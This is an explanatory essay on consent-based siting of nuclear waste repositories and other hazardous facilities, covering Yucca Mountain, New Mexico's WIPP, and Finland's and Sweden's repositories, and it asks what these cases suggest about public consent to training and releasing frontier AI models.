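# Consent-based siting and public hearings for hazardous facilities as models for AI

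## What is consent-based siting, and why might it matter for AI?

Consent-based siting is a way of choosing where to put a hazardous facility. The developer, usually a government agency or a company, builds only where the host governments or communities agree. The host community is the municipality, county or Indigenous nation where the facility would stand. Agreement usually comes in stages, and the host can withdraw before a stated point. Since the 1980s several countries have adopted the method for repositories, deep underground facilities for permanently disposing of radioactive waste. The Keystone Policy Center's *Consent-Based Siting*, a guide to a training programme for American local governments, extends the idea to wind farms, airport expansions, landfills and affordable housing.

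These projects benefit many people but burden the place that hosts them. A whole country uses the electricity from its reactors, while the community that takes the spent fuel bears the risk, the traffic and the stigma. *Facility Siting and Public Opposition* (O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson, 1983) describes three Massachusetts communities that won state legislation in 1979 to keep hazardous waste plants out. Only a tiny minority of their citizens opposed processing such waste in proper facilities anywhere. Each refusal made sense to the people behind it, but the state ended up with almost nowhere to treat its waste.

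A few companies decide when to build and release more capable frontier AI models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, and people with no part in the decision live with the results. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence says nobody should build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything without strong public buy-in, among other conditions. Siting is one of the few fields in which governments have had to work out how to ask the public in practice.

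### How officials used to choose sites

For most of the twentieth century, American developers looked for the cheapest workable location, announced it and built there. By the 1970s they also had to defend their choice. O'Hare and colleagues call the resulting pattern "Decide-Announce-Defend", a label they credit to the researcher Dennis Ducsik.

Developers first choose the technology and the site with their engineers, market analysts and lawyers. Most cannot force anyone to sell land, so they often keep their plans quiet until they hold options on it. Then they announce a single package, perhaps with a few alternatives that nobody takes seriously. Residents get their first hearing only when the developers apply for permits, and by then they have no reason to expect the plans to change. So they use their power to delay the project through permit challenges, demands for more studies and lawsuits.

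In Searsport, Maine, this went wrong even though the town was a willing host. Unemployment there was 21% in 1977, and most residents wanted industry. In 1974 the utility Central Maine Power chose Sears Island, next to the town, for a nuclear plant. It optioned the land and began putting up a weather tower, while denying that the island was its preferred site. When the truth came out, people in the surrounding towns, who stood to gain no tax revenue, felt deceived, and they organised against the plant. The company opened an information office in January 1975, but by then most people had made up their minds. It later gave up the nuclear plan. The immediate cause was a federal regulator's long delay over a rule about earthquake faults, but O'Hare and colleagues think the controversy contributed to the delay.

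The same approach had worked a few years earlier in nearby Wiscasset, which got its nuclear plant between 1966 and 1972 with hardly any resistance. The change was partly legal, because the environmental statutes of the early 1970s gave opponents rules they could enforce in court. After that, developers often lost. In New England alone, thirteen attempts to build an oil refinery failed within about ten years.

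Radioactive waste facilities also proved hard to site. By 1994, according to *Alternatives to NIMBY gridlock* (NIMBY means "not in my backyard"), neither Canada nor the United States had sited a new one in more than two decades. The U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, a federal body of scientists and engineers, reviewed 24 siting efforts in ten countries in *Designing a Process for Selecting a Site for a Deep-Mined, Geologic Repository* (2015). It found that in most cases officials had at first expected government power or scientific authority to be enough to get their chosen site accepted. By the mid-1980s, that expectation looked unrealistic. Only Finland avoided a major setback, and interruptions elsewhere lasted from two years to several decades.

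*Hazardous Waste Facility Siting*, a chapter in a National Academies volume, identifies three assumptions that explain why central governments' authority was not enough. Governments assumed that an unbiased technical process with the usual hearings would calm local fears, that people trusted them enough to tolerate the outcome, and that committed opponents would not get lower levels of government to resist. Where those assumptions fail, overriding a community tends to intensify and spread the opposition.

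The Review Board found that consent-based processes had led to a site in some countries but not in others, so asking for agreement does not guarantee success. It also found that the processes differed considerably in who consents, how they do so, and how late they can withdraw consent.

### Four degrees of public power

An official who promises to "involve the public" may be offering very little or a great deal. It helps to keep four degrees apart:

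- Being informed: the developer or the authority publishes its plans. The impact studies for early American nuclear plants were public, but they filled a library cart and few non-experts could follow them, as *Can Collaboration Succeed in Siting a Spent Nuclear Fuel Facility* (2025) recounts.
- Being consulted: the authority has a duty to hear people before deciding, and the decision stays with the authority. At federal hearings on those same plants, residents could make brief statements but could not stop a project.
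- Negotiating a binding agreement: the host bargains for payments, safeguards or powers of oversight. In 2023 New Mexico, which hosts a repository for waste from nuclear weapons work, got the US Energy Department to agree to stop shipments on evidence of a threat to health or the environment.
- Holding a veto: the host has a legal power to stop the project. Finland's government cannot overrule a municipal council that rejects a repository, as Metlay (2013), in *Consent-Based Siting: What Have We Learned?*, explains.

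Consultation can still change policy. After hearing objections, US officials revised their evacuation guidelines and their limits on population near reactors. But consultation differs from consent. In the late 1970s an advisory group to President Carter proposed "consultation and concurrence" for repositories, meaning that a state would have to agree to each step before the next began. As Metlay recounts, Congress instead wrote "consultation and cooperation" into the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, and that one-word change replaced consent with consultation. The Blue Ribbon Commission, which reviewed US nuclear waste policy under President Obama, revived the consent-based approach. In early 2025 the Energy Department's programme for siting a spent fuel storage facility changed its name from "consent-based" to "collaboration-based" siting, although according to the 2025 review the principles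 of engagement are unchanged.

Some vetoes are conditional, meaning that a higher body can override them. Nevada formally objected to a repository at Yucca Mountain in 2002, but majorities in both houses of Congress overrode the objection.

A community can have the power to bargain over a facility without the power to veto it. Massachusetts, drawing on the work of O'Hare and colleagues, passed a law under which the developer of a hazardous waste plant and the host community must negotiate a settlement. The law limits the grounds on which the community can exclude the plant, and an arbitrator settles any deadlock. The community may get better terms this way, but it cannot simply refuse. The Keystone Policy Center defines consent-based siting as the power to veto a project or to negotiate an agreement with sufficient benefits. That definition is loose enough that the Massachusetts process might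 qualify, but it probably shouldn't, because signing an agreement expresses consent only if the community could have refused.

### What counts as consent

Much of the theory of consent comes from medicine and research ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011) describes how the requirement spread in research as a reaction to abuses. After the Nazi experiments, the Nuremberg Code made the voluntary consent of human subjects "absolutely essential". Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent* says informed consent basically means "autonomous authorization", meaning that a person freely gives permission for something. Several things that are treated as consent in siting disputes do not meet that definition.

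Residents can acquiesce to a hazardous facility without having authorised it. Seabrook, New Hampshire, agreed in 1969 to sell its old landfill as the site for a nuclear plant. Construction then brought noise, cut off access to the harbor and worsened a water shortage. Residents voted against the plant in 1976 and 1977, but the referenda were non-binding and construction continued. By the early 1980s the project had halved the town's tax rate, and most residents seemed to put up with it for that reason.

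Majority support also differs from consent. A poll can show that most people like a project without anyone having given permission for it, and a vote can be about something else. *A better way to store nuclear waste* (Tuler and Webler, 2021) describes a company that wanted to store spent fuel in Texas and claimed local consent based on a narrow majority in a bond vote. The ballot had not asked whether the county should take radioactive waste.

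Compensation accepted afterwards does not amount to consent. During the Second World War, the US government moved homesteaders off their land at Los Alamos, New Mexico, without properly seeking their permission. According to *Best Practices for Consent-Based Siting of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (2024), many of them were Hispanic and accepted minimal payment out of fear and because of a language barrier. Their descendants sued in 2000, too late under the statute of limitations. Congress then acknowledged the wrong, some sixty years after it was done, by authorising a $10 million fund.

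The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent: Meaning and Elements* lists seven components of valid consent in medicine: competence, voluntariness, disclosure, a recommendation, understanding, a decision, and an authorization. For communities, the usual conditions are information, freedom to refuse, authority to speak for others, and a chance to withdraw.

Tuler and Webler consider residents' understanding adequate if the consequences of saying yes or no turn out reasonably close to what the residents expected, even if they know less than the experts. Whoever seeks consent must also ask before deciding, which rules out the Decide-Announce-Defend approach.

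Whether a community is free to refuse is harder to judge. Tuler and Webler use the term "situational coercion" for a community so desperate that it cannot turn down any offer with benefits attached. This is a practical concern because the Review Board found that developers tend to look for repository sites in economically underdeveloped areas and around existing nuclear plants. But a community that has borne more than its share of risk may use the negotiation to get something in return, and refusing to deal with poor communities would take that option away from them. Tuler and Webler offer no clear test for telling a fair benefit from a bribe, and there may not be one.

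In consent-based siting, some people consent on behalf of others, which has no close parallel in ordinary medical consent, where competent patients decide about their own bodies. A council that accepts a repository also binds the residents who voted against it. In Japan, the mayor of Toyo volunteered the town for a first study, met immediate local opposition, and then lost office in an election that served as a referendum on the offer. Counties, tribes and states may all claim a say over the same site. In one US survey cited in the 2025 review, 56% of respondents thought the local population should have a veto, while only 27% would give the state governor both a voice and a veto. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples sets a separate standard of free, prior and informed consent for Indigenous peoples.

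A right of withdrawal lets a host community leave the siting process, usually until a stated point such as the grant of a license or the start of construction. In 1992 the Swedish waste company SKB wrote to all 286 municipalities to ask whether any would allow a feasibility study, on the understanding that they could withdraw at any time. Two in the north showed interest, then asked the company to leave after their citizens voted against it. The right matters because a community agrees to the early stages knowing little about the rock or the design, and learns more as the work proceeds.

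### Training runs, clusters and weights

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Software sets these numbers during a training run. It feeds the model huge amounts of data, measures how far the outputs fall short of a target, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a frontier model, a run can last for months and requires a training cluster, which consists of thousands of specialised chips in one or more data centers, connected so that they can work on one computation. The finished weights are computer files that can run on other machines far from the cluster.

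A developer can then release the model in two main ways. In a hosted release, it offers the model as an online service and keeps the weights, so it can change the model or switch it off. In an open-weight release, it publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run them, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

### A building, an experiment and an exposure

"Consent to AI" could therefore mean consent to a data center, a training run or a release, and different people have a stake in each.

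A data center uses land, electricity and often water. It may be noisy, and it may pay local taxes. The people most directly affected live near it or share its power grid, so this is the AI case closest to ordinary siting. But a town that approves a data center learns little about what will run inside, because the same building could be used to train a frontier model one year and run an older one for users the next.

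A training run resembles an experiment, because developers can forecast some broad measures of performance beforehand but cannot reliably foresee every ability or tendency of the finished model until they test it. The comparison with medical research is loose, since nobody enrols as a subject and a model that never leaves the company might affect no one outside it. Still, some risks can arise before release, for instance if thieves copy the weights or the company uses the model internally. People who live near the computing cluster are not especially exposed to these risks.

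Releasing an AI model exposes people in many countries to it, or to what others do with it. Users choose that exposure, but the target of a fraud committed with the model's help does not. The form of release also determines whether a right to withdraw consent could have any effect. A developer can shut down a hosted model if the public changes its mind, but an open-weight model will keep running wherever someone has kept a copy.

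## Why did Yucca Mountain fail, and what did the Blue Ribbon Commission propose?

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 began the search that ended at Yucca Mountain, a desert ridge about 90 miles northwest of Las Vegas. Utilities paid a fee on every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity. In return, the Energy Department contracted to start taking their spent fuel by 31 January 1998. Congress rejected the idea that a state must agree to each step, but it gave states a right to object.

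### A veto that Congress could override

The original Act set out this sequence:

1. The department wrote siting guidelines, consulted the governors concerned and nominated at least five sites for the first repository, as the U.S. Code (2008) sets out.
2. It recommended three of them to the President for "characterization", which meant years of drilling and testing.
3. The President chose one site and recommended it to Congress.
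4. The state's governor or legislature could then send Congress a notice of disapproval, under the U.S. Code's *Participation of States*. The U.S. Code's *Participation of Indian tribes* gives a tribe the same right, but only for a site on its reservation.
5. A notice sent within 60 days blocked the site unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it within 90 days of continuous session, according to PolicyRisk's *Review of Repository Site Selection*, a summary of the statute.

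Congress could override the state's veto by a simple majority in each house, and special rules kept opponents from blocking the resolution in committee. If Congress did nothing, the veto stood. That gave the veto some force as long as legislators from many states feared that their own state might be chosen next. The Act encouraged that fear by providing for a second repository, which most people expected to be in the East.

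In May 1986 President Reagan approved three sites for study: Yucca Mountain, Hanford in Washington state, and Deaf Smith County in Texas. On the same day the Department of Energy suspended its search for a second repository site, which had alarmed voters in seven eastern and midwestern states. The cost of studying each western site was approaching a billion dollars or more. In December 1987 Congress amended the Nuclear Waste Policy Act and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain. Nevadans still call the amendment the "Screw Nevada bill". At the time, the Speaker of the House came from Texas and the House majority leader from Washington state, while Nevada had only four members of Congress.

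Nevada kept its right to object, but the amendment made an override much more likely because every other state now had a reason to vote for the one site left. The amended Act (reprinted in Department of Energy, 2023) also provided for a benefits agreement that would have paid Nevada $10 million a year before the first waste arrived and $20 million a year afterwards. Nevada never signed the agreement, which would have required it to waive its right to object.

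### How Nevada lost the vote and stopped the project

By 2002 the Department of Energy had spent 12 years and $6.8 billion studying the mountain, according to PBS (2002), and Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham declared it scientifically sound. LCV, an environmental campaign group that opposed the repository, cites two official reviews from that winter that raised doubts. Congress's auditors counted 293 unresolved technical issues, and the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board rated the basis for the department's performance estimates "weak to moderate".

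President Bush recommended the site on 15 February, and Governor Kenny Guinn sent Nevada's notice of disapproval on 8 April. A House committee voted 41 to 6 to override the disapproval, the American Institute of Physics reported (AIP 2002). The full House passed the override resolution by 306 to 117 on 8 May, and the Senate passed it by voice vote on 9 July, according to ProPublica's legislative record. The Senate had first voted 60 to 39 to take it up. The President signed the resolution on 23 July, and it became *Public Law 107–200* (Congress 2002).

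Nevada had lost the only vote the Act gave it, but it could still obstruct the project. Its state engineer had refused the department's applications for water in 2000. Its lawyers sued repeatedly and prepared more than 200 challenges to the licence. Harry Reid, one of its senators, became Senate majority leader in 2007, and Barack Obama campaigned against the repository in 2008. The department applied for a construction licence in June 2008 but asked to withdraw it in March 2010, and Congress stopped paying for the work.

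A federal court later ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses such facilities, to continue reviewing the application with the money it had left. Its staff finished in January 2015 and found that the design met most safety requirements. They advised against a construction licence for the time being, partly because the department still lacked the land and water rights. No judge ever heard Nevada's technical challenges, so the safety case remains untested. The country had spent about $15 billion on the project. The law still names Yucca Mountain, but *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (Patteson, 2026) describes the site as uncompleted and abandoned.

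The outcome was partly luck, since the project might have survived in a state with a less powerful senator. But an unwilling state only has to stop a repository once, and it will get many chances because the project needs decades of permits and yearly appropriations.

### New Mexico's bargain

New Mexico had no veto over the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, which opened in 1999. The repository lies about 2,150 feet down in a salt bed near Carlsbad and takes transuranic waste, mostly clothing, tools and debris contaminated with plutonium from nuclear weapons work. Carlsbad's leaders invited the project in the early 1970s, when the local potash mines were in decline, but the state was warier. Energy officials at first told the state it could veto the plant, but the 1979 law that authorised construction offered only consultation and cooperation.

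So the state's attorney general sued in 1981, and the department settled by signing agreements that a court could enforce. New Mexico got extra geological tests, a role in monitoring, a procedure for settling disputes, and help with roads and emergency services. Another lawsuit, in 1991, stopped the department from bringing in waste before Congress had set the land aside. When Congress did so in 1992, it banned spent fuel and high-level waste from the site and capped the total volume. It also required the Environmental Protection Agency to certify the plant and review it every five years, and it authorised payments to the state of $20 million a year for more than a decade. New Mexico also issues the plant's hazardous waste permit, and when that permit came up for renewal, the state won the department's 2023 promise about stopping shipments.

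The state also had its own scientists in the Environmental Evaluation Group, a small team that began work in 1978. It checked the Energy Department's studies, monitored the surroundings and published what it found. The department funded the group, but its independence came from its employer, which was first the state and, from 1989, a state university. The group had no power to block the department's plans, but the department did change them in response to its work. In 1981 the group pressed for a borehole near the planned waste rooms to be drilled deeper. The drillers hit a reservoir of pressurised brine, and the department moved the rooms. The group also objected to the first shipping container because it had only one layer of containment, and the department replaced it with one that had two. The group closed in 2004 after the department stopped its funding.

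The plant is an imperfect comparison with Yucca Mountain because its waste is less radioactive and it had a willing town from the start. But New Mexico's experience suggests that a host without a veto can still gain a good deal of control if it can enforce its agreements and has experts who can tell it what to ask for. Carlsbad's leaders also kept supporting the plant after a waste drum burst underground in 2014 and closed it for nearly three years.

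### The negotiator who looked for volunteers

The 1987 amendments that singled out Nevada also created a Nuclear Waste Negotiator, an official outside the Energy Department who would look for a state or tribe willing to host a repository or a storage facility. David Leroy, a former lieutenant governor of Idaho, took the post in 1990. Communities could apply for study grants, starting at $100,000, without committing to anything.

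Roughly twenty tribes and counties applied, and most were tribes. The few counties soon dropped out. Voters in Grant County, North Dakota, recalled the commissioners who had applied. Wyoming's governor stopped Fremont County's bid, and Utah's governor stopped San Juan County's. Tribes did not need a governor's permission, which helps explain why they stayed in longer.

The negotiator had little to offer potential hosts. Any agreement would take effect only if Congress enacted it. The law also tied storage to progress on a repository that was already late, so a host could reasonably fear that "temporary" storage would become permanent. Congress cut off the larger study grants in 1993, and the office expired in January 1995 without an agreement.

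Several tribes split over the offer. The Sac and Fox Nation in Oklahoma took a grant, and its members then voted 70 to 5 to leave the programme. The Mescalero Apache in New Mexico negotiated directly with utilities. Tribal members rejected the project 490 to 362 in January 1995 and approved it 593 to 372 that March, but the talks collapsed a year later. The Skull Valley Band of Goshutes, a tribe of about 120 people in Tooele County, Utah, signed a lease with a group of utilities in 1997, though some members fought it. Utah opposed the plan for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the facility in 2006, but the Interior Department refused to approve the lease, and the utilities never built it.

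Critics accused the government of targeting poor reservations with offers of money. Tribal leaders who wanted the projects answered that outsiders were telling sovereign nations what they could do with their own land. Both complaints seem fair. The tribes had few other offers, and when they said yes, the state or federal government usually obstructed the project.

### What the commission proposed

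The Obama administration set up the Blue Ribbon Commission in 2010, as it was closing down Yucca Mountain, and told it not to judge any particular site. Lee Hamilton, a former congressman, and Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, chaired it. In the Blue Ribbon Commission on America’s Nuclear Future's *Report to the Secretary of Energy* (2012), the members concluded that forcing a site on an unwilling state or community takes longer, costs more and is less likely to work. They pointed to the New Mexico plant and to recent progress in Finland, France, Spain and Sweden. (Spain has since given up the storage site it had just chosen.)

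The Blue Ribbon Commission recommended a process that was "explicitly adaptive, staged, and consent-based". Communities would volunteer, although the developer could also approach places that looked suitable. The commission thought a process fixed in detail at the start was unlikely to work. It wanted milestones by which Congress could judge progress, but no inflexible deadlines. It also wanted regulators to write general safety standards before anyone picked a site, because people are more likely to trust a standard that wasn't written for a particular place. Congress had ordered a separate standard just for Yucca Mountain.

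The commission proposed that a new organisation run the waste programme, because the Energy Department's record had inspired little trust. It favoured a federal corporation whose board the President would nominate and the Senate confirm. The corporation would need reliable access to the utilities' fees. The fees brought in about $750 million a year at the time, and $27 billion had built up unspent, but the programme still had to compete for its budget every year.

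The Blue Ribbon Commission proposed a "flexible and substantial incentive program" for hosts. It also proposed giving states and tribes direct authority over the parts of regulation, permitting and operations where they could exercise it effectively.

The commission suggested 15 to 20 years for finding a repository site, studying it and getting it licensed. Construction would come afterwards. A storage facility might take 5 to 10 years.

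Many people had asked the commission to define consent. It replied that each potential host had to answer that question for itself, "using whatever means and timing it sees fit". It proposed that a "good gauge" of consent would be whether the host state, tribe and local community were willing to sign legally binding agreements with the facility's operator.

### Who signs, who can block, and when it becomes final

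A signed, binding agreement is better evidence of consent than a poll or a supportive resolution from a county board, because the host has to read the terms and gains rights it can enforce. But defining consent this way doesn't settle the hardest cases.

The commission's list of signatories covers the host state, tribes and local communities, but does not settle whether a neighbouring county or a town on the rail route counts. For transport, the commission recommended extensive involvement in planning, which is consultation rather than consent. The commission also did not settle who acts for a signatory. A county board could sign with or without a referendum and still meet the test.

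If every listed government must sign, then each has a veto. But the commission did not recommend writing that veto into law. It required only that all affected levels of government have at least a "meaningful consultative role". The issue arose almost at once, in March 2012, when Nye County, where Yucca Mountain stands, wrote to the Energy Secretary that it consented to host the repository, and Nevada's governor wrote that the state did not. On the most natural reading of the commission's test for consent, Nevada's refusal settles the matter, and the people who live closest cannot override it. That protects a state from a bargain made by one poor county, but it also gives the state the power that had already ended the Wyoming and Utah bids.

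The commission set no date at which consent becomes final, whereas Finland and Sweden fix a formal point of decision by law. Presumably a host could leave freely until it signed a contract, and after that its right to leave would depend on the terms. A group of senators proposed a more precise rule in a 2013 bill, which never passed. It would have required the governor, the local government and any affected tribe to sign a consent agreement, which would have bound everyone once Congress ratified it.

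A binding agreement may also protect a host less than it appears to. The utilities had binding contracts that required the government to start taking their spent fuel in 1998. The government broke them, and by 2012 it owed billions of dollars in damages, as the Blue Ribbon Commission noted, while the spent fuel stayed where it was. A community whose agreement promised that its waste would leave by a certain year might likewise receive damages but still have the waste. New Mexico's permit power probably protects the state better than a contract claim would, since the state can use it without first proving a breach in court.

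### Agreement without a new law

Congress never created the corporation the commission proposed or rewrote the siting rules, but the Energy Department took up consent-based siting itself. It published a draft process in January 2017, dropped the effort under the first Trump administration, and revived it in 2021 for storage only. In 2023 it gave about $26 million to groups that would talk with communities about what hosting might involve. It was not yet asking for volunteers, and the Nuclear Waste Policy Act still barred it from building a storage facility until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed the construction of a repository.

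Private companies tried to open storage sites before the federal government did. In September 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed Interim Storage Partners to store spent fuel in Andrews County, Texas, for 40 years. The county's commissioners had once supported the plan but voted against it that July, and the state had just passed a law to keep such waste out. Texas and a local landowner, Fasken Land and Minerals, challenged the licence and won in a federal appeals court.

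The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six to three in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* in June 2025. The majority held that only a party to the licensing proceeding can challenge its outcome in court. Texas had sent comments but never asked to become a party, and the regulators had rejected Fasken's request to be one, so the licence stood. The Court did not decide whether federal law lets the regulators license private storage away from a reactor, though the majority indicated some sympathy for the view that it does. The three dissenters would have heard the case and thrown out the licence.

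So a federal licence for private storage does not require a state's consent, and a state that objects has to join the licensing proceeding early to be able to challenge the licence in court. This gives states even less say than Nevada had. In practice, though, a licence has not been enough. Another company, Holtec, held one for a site in New Mexico that nearby cities and counties had backed. But the state had passed a law against it, and Holtec gave up the site later in 2025.

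### Is a governor's offer enough?

By 2026 some governors were asking for the waste. Early that year the Department of Energy invited states to bid for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would combine fuel enrichment, reprocessing and the final disposal of used fuel, and possibly reactors and data centers. The department's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) reports 28 applications from 26 states. On 28 July the department signed memorandums of understanding with Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana, Idaho and Oklahoma. It said a campus could bring up to $50 billion of investment and nearly 25,000 jobs. Portuondo (2026), in *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home*, describes Republican politicians competing for something their predecessors had avoided for decades.

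The memorandums committed the states to "continue exploring" the idea. The Associated Press' *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026) went further, reporting that the five had agreed to accept waste from around the country in exchange for federal help. By the commission's gauge, a host agreement could count as consent, but a promise to explore does not. On 1 December the department announced that it would draft host agreements with Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma. The announcement left out Idaho and Louisiana and gave no timetable, according to KSL's *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus*. Federal law would probably have to change before any of the three could take a repository, since the Act still provides for only one, in Nevada. Bennett-Steele's *Hurdles remain in Oklahoma’s path to nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026) reports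 that Oklahoma officials acknowledge federal policy would have to change first.

There is a case for starting with governors, since voters elect them and the 1982 Act already lets them object on a state's behalf. A governor's support also removes the main obstacle local volunteers have faced, which is opposition from their own state. Utah's proposed campus would be in Tooele County, where the state spent years fighting the Skull Valley Band's storage project. In the 1980s, Tennessee blocked a federal storage facility that local officials in Oak Ridge were willing to accept with conditions.

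It does not supply the other signatures. A governor answers to the whole state, and most voters will live far from the site but share in the tax revenue and jobs. The same imbalance, on a larger scale, led 49 states to settle on Nevada. A governor also leaves office long before a repository opens. Bill Lee of Tennessee and Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma, who both welcomed the July memorandums, finish their terms in January 2027.

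In Utah, a state senator has proposed a special zone for nuclear development that could allow long-term storage and disposal of waste. The bill could give Tooele County a formal say or take one away, depending on how the legislature writes it. HEAL Utah, an environmental group, wants the state to keep out all waste from other states, and it worries about communities along the transport routes as well as those near the site.

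Oklahoma has not chosen a site, according to Focal News' *Oklahoma Moves Closer to Hosting $50 Billion Nuclear Campus* (2026), so no particular community could have consented. The city of Woodward has said it wants to learn more. The Cheyenne and Arapaho Tribes have members and land there and are building a casino. Focal News' *Oklahoma Tribes Seek Answers on Nuclear Campus as Woodward Signals Interest* (2026) reports that their governor, Reggie Wassana, said in early December that tribes with ties to the interested towns had not received clear information about the project. The same week, Pablo (2026), in *Oklahoma officials praise, while tribal leaders pan consultation provisions*, described a new permitting law that limits tribal consultation on energy projects. The state and the department could still make the host agreement conditional on the signatures of the chosen county and the affected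 tribes; otherwise, it will record only the state government's consent.

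## Why did some communities agree to host a repository, and did payment matter?

In Finland and Sweden, the municipal council's approval matters most, and both countries have found a host for their spent fuel this way. Switzerland let a canton's voters decide, but the federal parliament removed that power after the voters refused twice.

### How Eurajoki changed its mind

Under Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, a repository developer must first obtain a "decision in principle" from the government. The project must be in the "overall interest of society", according to the Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2001). The government can approve it only if the host municipality's council has agreed, and Parliament must then ratify the decision. Nobody can override a council's refusal, but the veto applies only to decisions in principle. When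 the developer later applies for an operating licence, the municipality only gives a statement, according to the Municipality of South Bruce's *Public Acceptance Through Transparency and Local Community Involvement*, a presentation on the Finnish process.

Eurajoki, a small municipality on Finland's west coast, has had a nuclear plant at Olkiluoto since the 1970s, but at first it did not want the waste. *First of its Kind* (Kari, 2020), a study of the municipality, describes how Eurajoki obtained a written promise in 1980 that the plant's owner, TVO, would not dispose of spent fuel there. The municipality restated its opposition in 1993, after TVO had picked Olkiluoto for detailed study. A year later the council turned neutral, and in 1995 the municipality signed a cooperation agreement with TVO. Around that time, a tax reform greatly affected the municipality's income, and Finland banned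 the export of spent fuel, so the waste had to stay in the country.

In the compensation negotiations that followed, Posiva, the waste company that TVO had set up with Finland's other nuclear utility, agreed to lease a manor house from the municipality and to lend it money for a new old people's home. On 24 January 2000 the council voted 20 to 7 in favour of the repository. The government approved it that December, and Parliament ratified the decision on 18 May 2001 (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2020). *Finland approves world's first waste site*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that Parliament voted 159 to 3, with 37 members absent.

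On 22 October 2026 the government granted Posiva the world's first operating licence for a spent fuel repository, covering up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium. Posiva must still finish its tests and pass a final inspection by the regulator before any waste goes in, and it has given no start date, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). It expects to place canisters until the 2120s. Eurajoki's council therefore first said yes more than 26 years before the repository could open, and more than a century before it is due to close. Posiva later sought new decisions in principle to enlarge the repository. The council could have vetoed those too, but it supported them, as Kari notes.

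### Sweden's conditional veto

Swedish law also requires the municipal council's approval, but the government can override a refusal if the repository is exceptionally important to the nation. It cannot do so if another municipality has a suitable site and would probably accept the facility, or if some other site looks more suitable. If every municipality refused, the government could impose a repository on the one with the best site, though it has never done so.

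Storuman and Malå were the two northern municipalities that showed interest after the waste company SKB's 1992 letter. About 71% of Storuman's voters rejected further work in 1995, and 54% of Malå's did so in 1997. SKB left both and then concentrated on municipalities that had nuclear facilities or were near them. It eventually asked three for permission to drill, and the councils of Oskarshamn and Östhammar consented, as the campaign group Beyond Nuclear (2025) recounts. Both municipalities have nuclear plants. The council of Tierp, which borders Östhammar but has no reactor, narrowly refused.

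The two remaining candidates competed for the repository but bargained together. In spring 2009, before SKB announced its choice, both signed an agreement under which the company and its owners would support local development worth 1.5 to 2 billion kronor. Three-quarters of that would go to the municipality that lost, partly offsetting the construction work and permanent jobs that the winner would get. The agreement also spared each council from having to promise more, or ask for less, than its rival for fear of ending up with nothing. SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, that June, mainly because the rock there was drier.

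Östhammar's council planned an advisory referendum on the repository for March 2018. That January, an environmental court advised the government not to approve the repository until SKB had answered doubts about whether its copper canisters would corrode. The municipality cancelled the referendum and waited while SKB produced more evidence. The council approved the project by 38 votes to 7 on 13 October 2020. The government approved it in January 2022, and construction began in January 2025.

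### Why these places agreed

A veto makes it easier to agree to the early stages, because a council that can stop the project later risks fairly little by letting geologists in. Once SKB had left Storuman and Malå, other councils could also see that it would accept a refusal. This probably helped in Oskarshamn and Östhammar. But every Swedish municipality had the same veto, and three used it or threatened to use it to keep the repository out. So although the veto may have been necessary for agreement, it can't explain why some places agreed and others refused.

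Trust in the regulator is a more likely explanation. The Finnish regulator and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). The ministry had asked for the regulator's opinion on the operating licence by the end of 2023, but the regulator did not give it until August 2026. Its willingness to keep the developer waiting is some evidence of independence. The contrast with Nevada also suggests that trust matters. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public attitudes toward siting a high-level nuclear waste repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and found that their willingness to accept the Yucca Mountain repository depended on how far they trusted the Energy Department to run it safely and how serious they thought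 the risk to future generations was.

Eurajoki's residents, though, did not need to feel safe to accept the repository. In a 2008 survey that Kari analyses, 42% of them considered disposal in Finnish bedrock unsafe, only 32% considered it safe, and 57% saw a substantial threat to the health of future generations. Yet 52% agreed that the two utilities' waste should be disposed of in Finland. In another series of polls, the share of residents who thought disposal was safe rose from 17% in 1984 to 53% in 2003, after Parliament's decision, then fell to 41% by 2008, when Posiva had been digging for four years. Some of the confidence in 2003 may have come from people coming to terms with a decision that was already final.

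Familiarity is the usual explanation for why nuclear towns are more willing to host a repository. Kawamoto, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Public perspectives on the design of fusion energy facilities*, note that towns with nuclear plants often come to see them as central to the community, and that some have gone on to consider hosting waste. Residents know people who work at the plant and have seen it run for decades without a serious accident. The plant also brings jobs and tax income, so it is hard to separate the effect of familiarity from that of money. Kari compared the two explanations and found both insufficient. In Eurajoki, it mattered more whether residents thought the repository would be good for the community as a whole and how they regarded the company.

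A more basic difficulty with all of these explanations is that the developers had looked for places that already had nuclear plants. Eurajoki and Östhammar had them, as did the runners-up, Loviisa and Oskarshamn, and Gyeongju in South Korea. TVO's 1985 screening produced a list of 102 locations. A geological process selected 101 of them, and TVO added Eurajoki, partly because the waste would not have to travel far. Posiva later added Loviisa for the same reasons. Posiva eventually judged all four finalists geologically suitable and found that the main differences between them were social, with the two nuclear municipalities readier to accept the facility.

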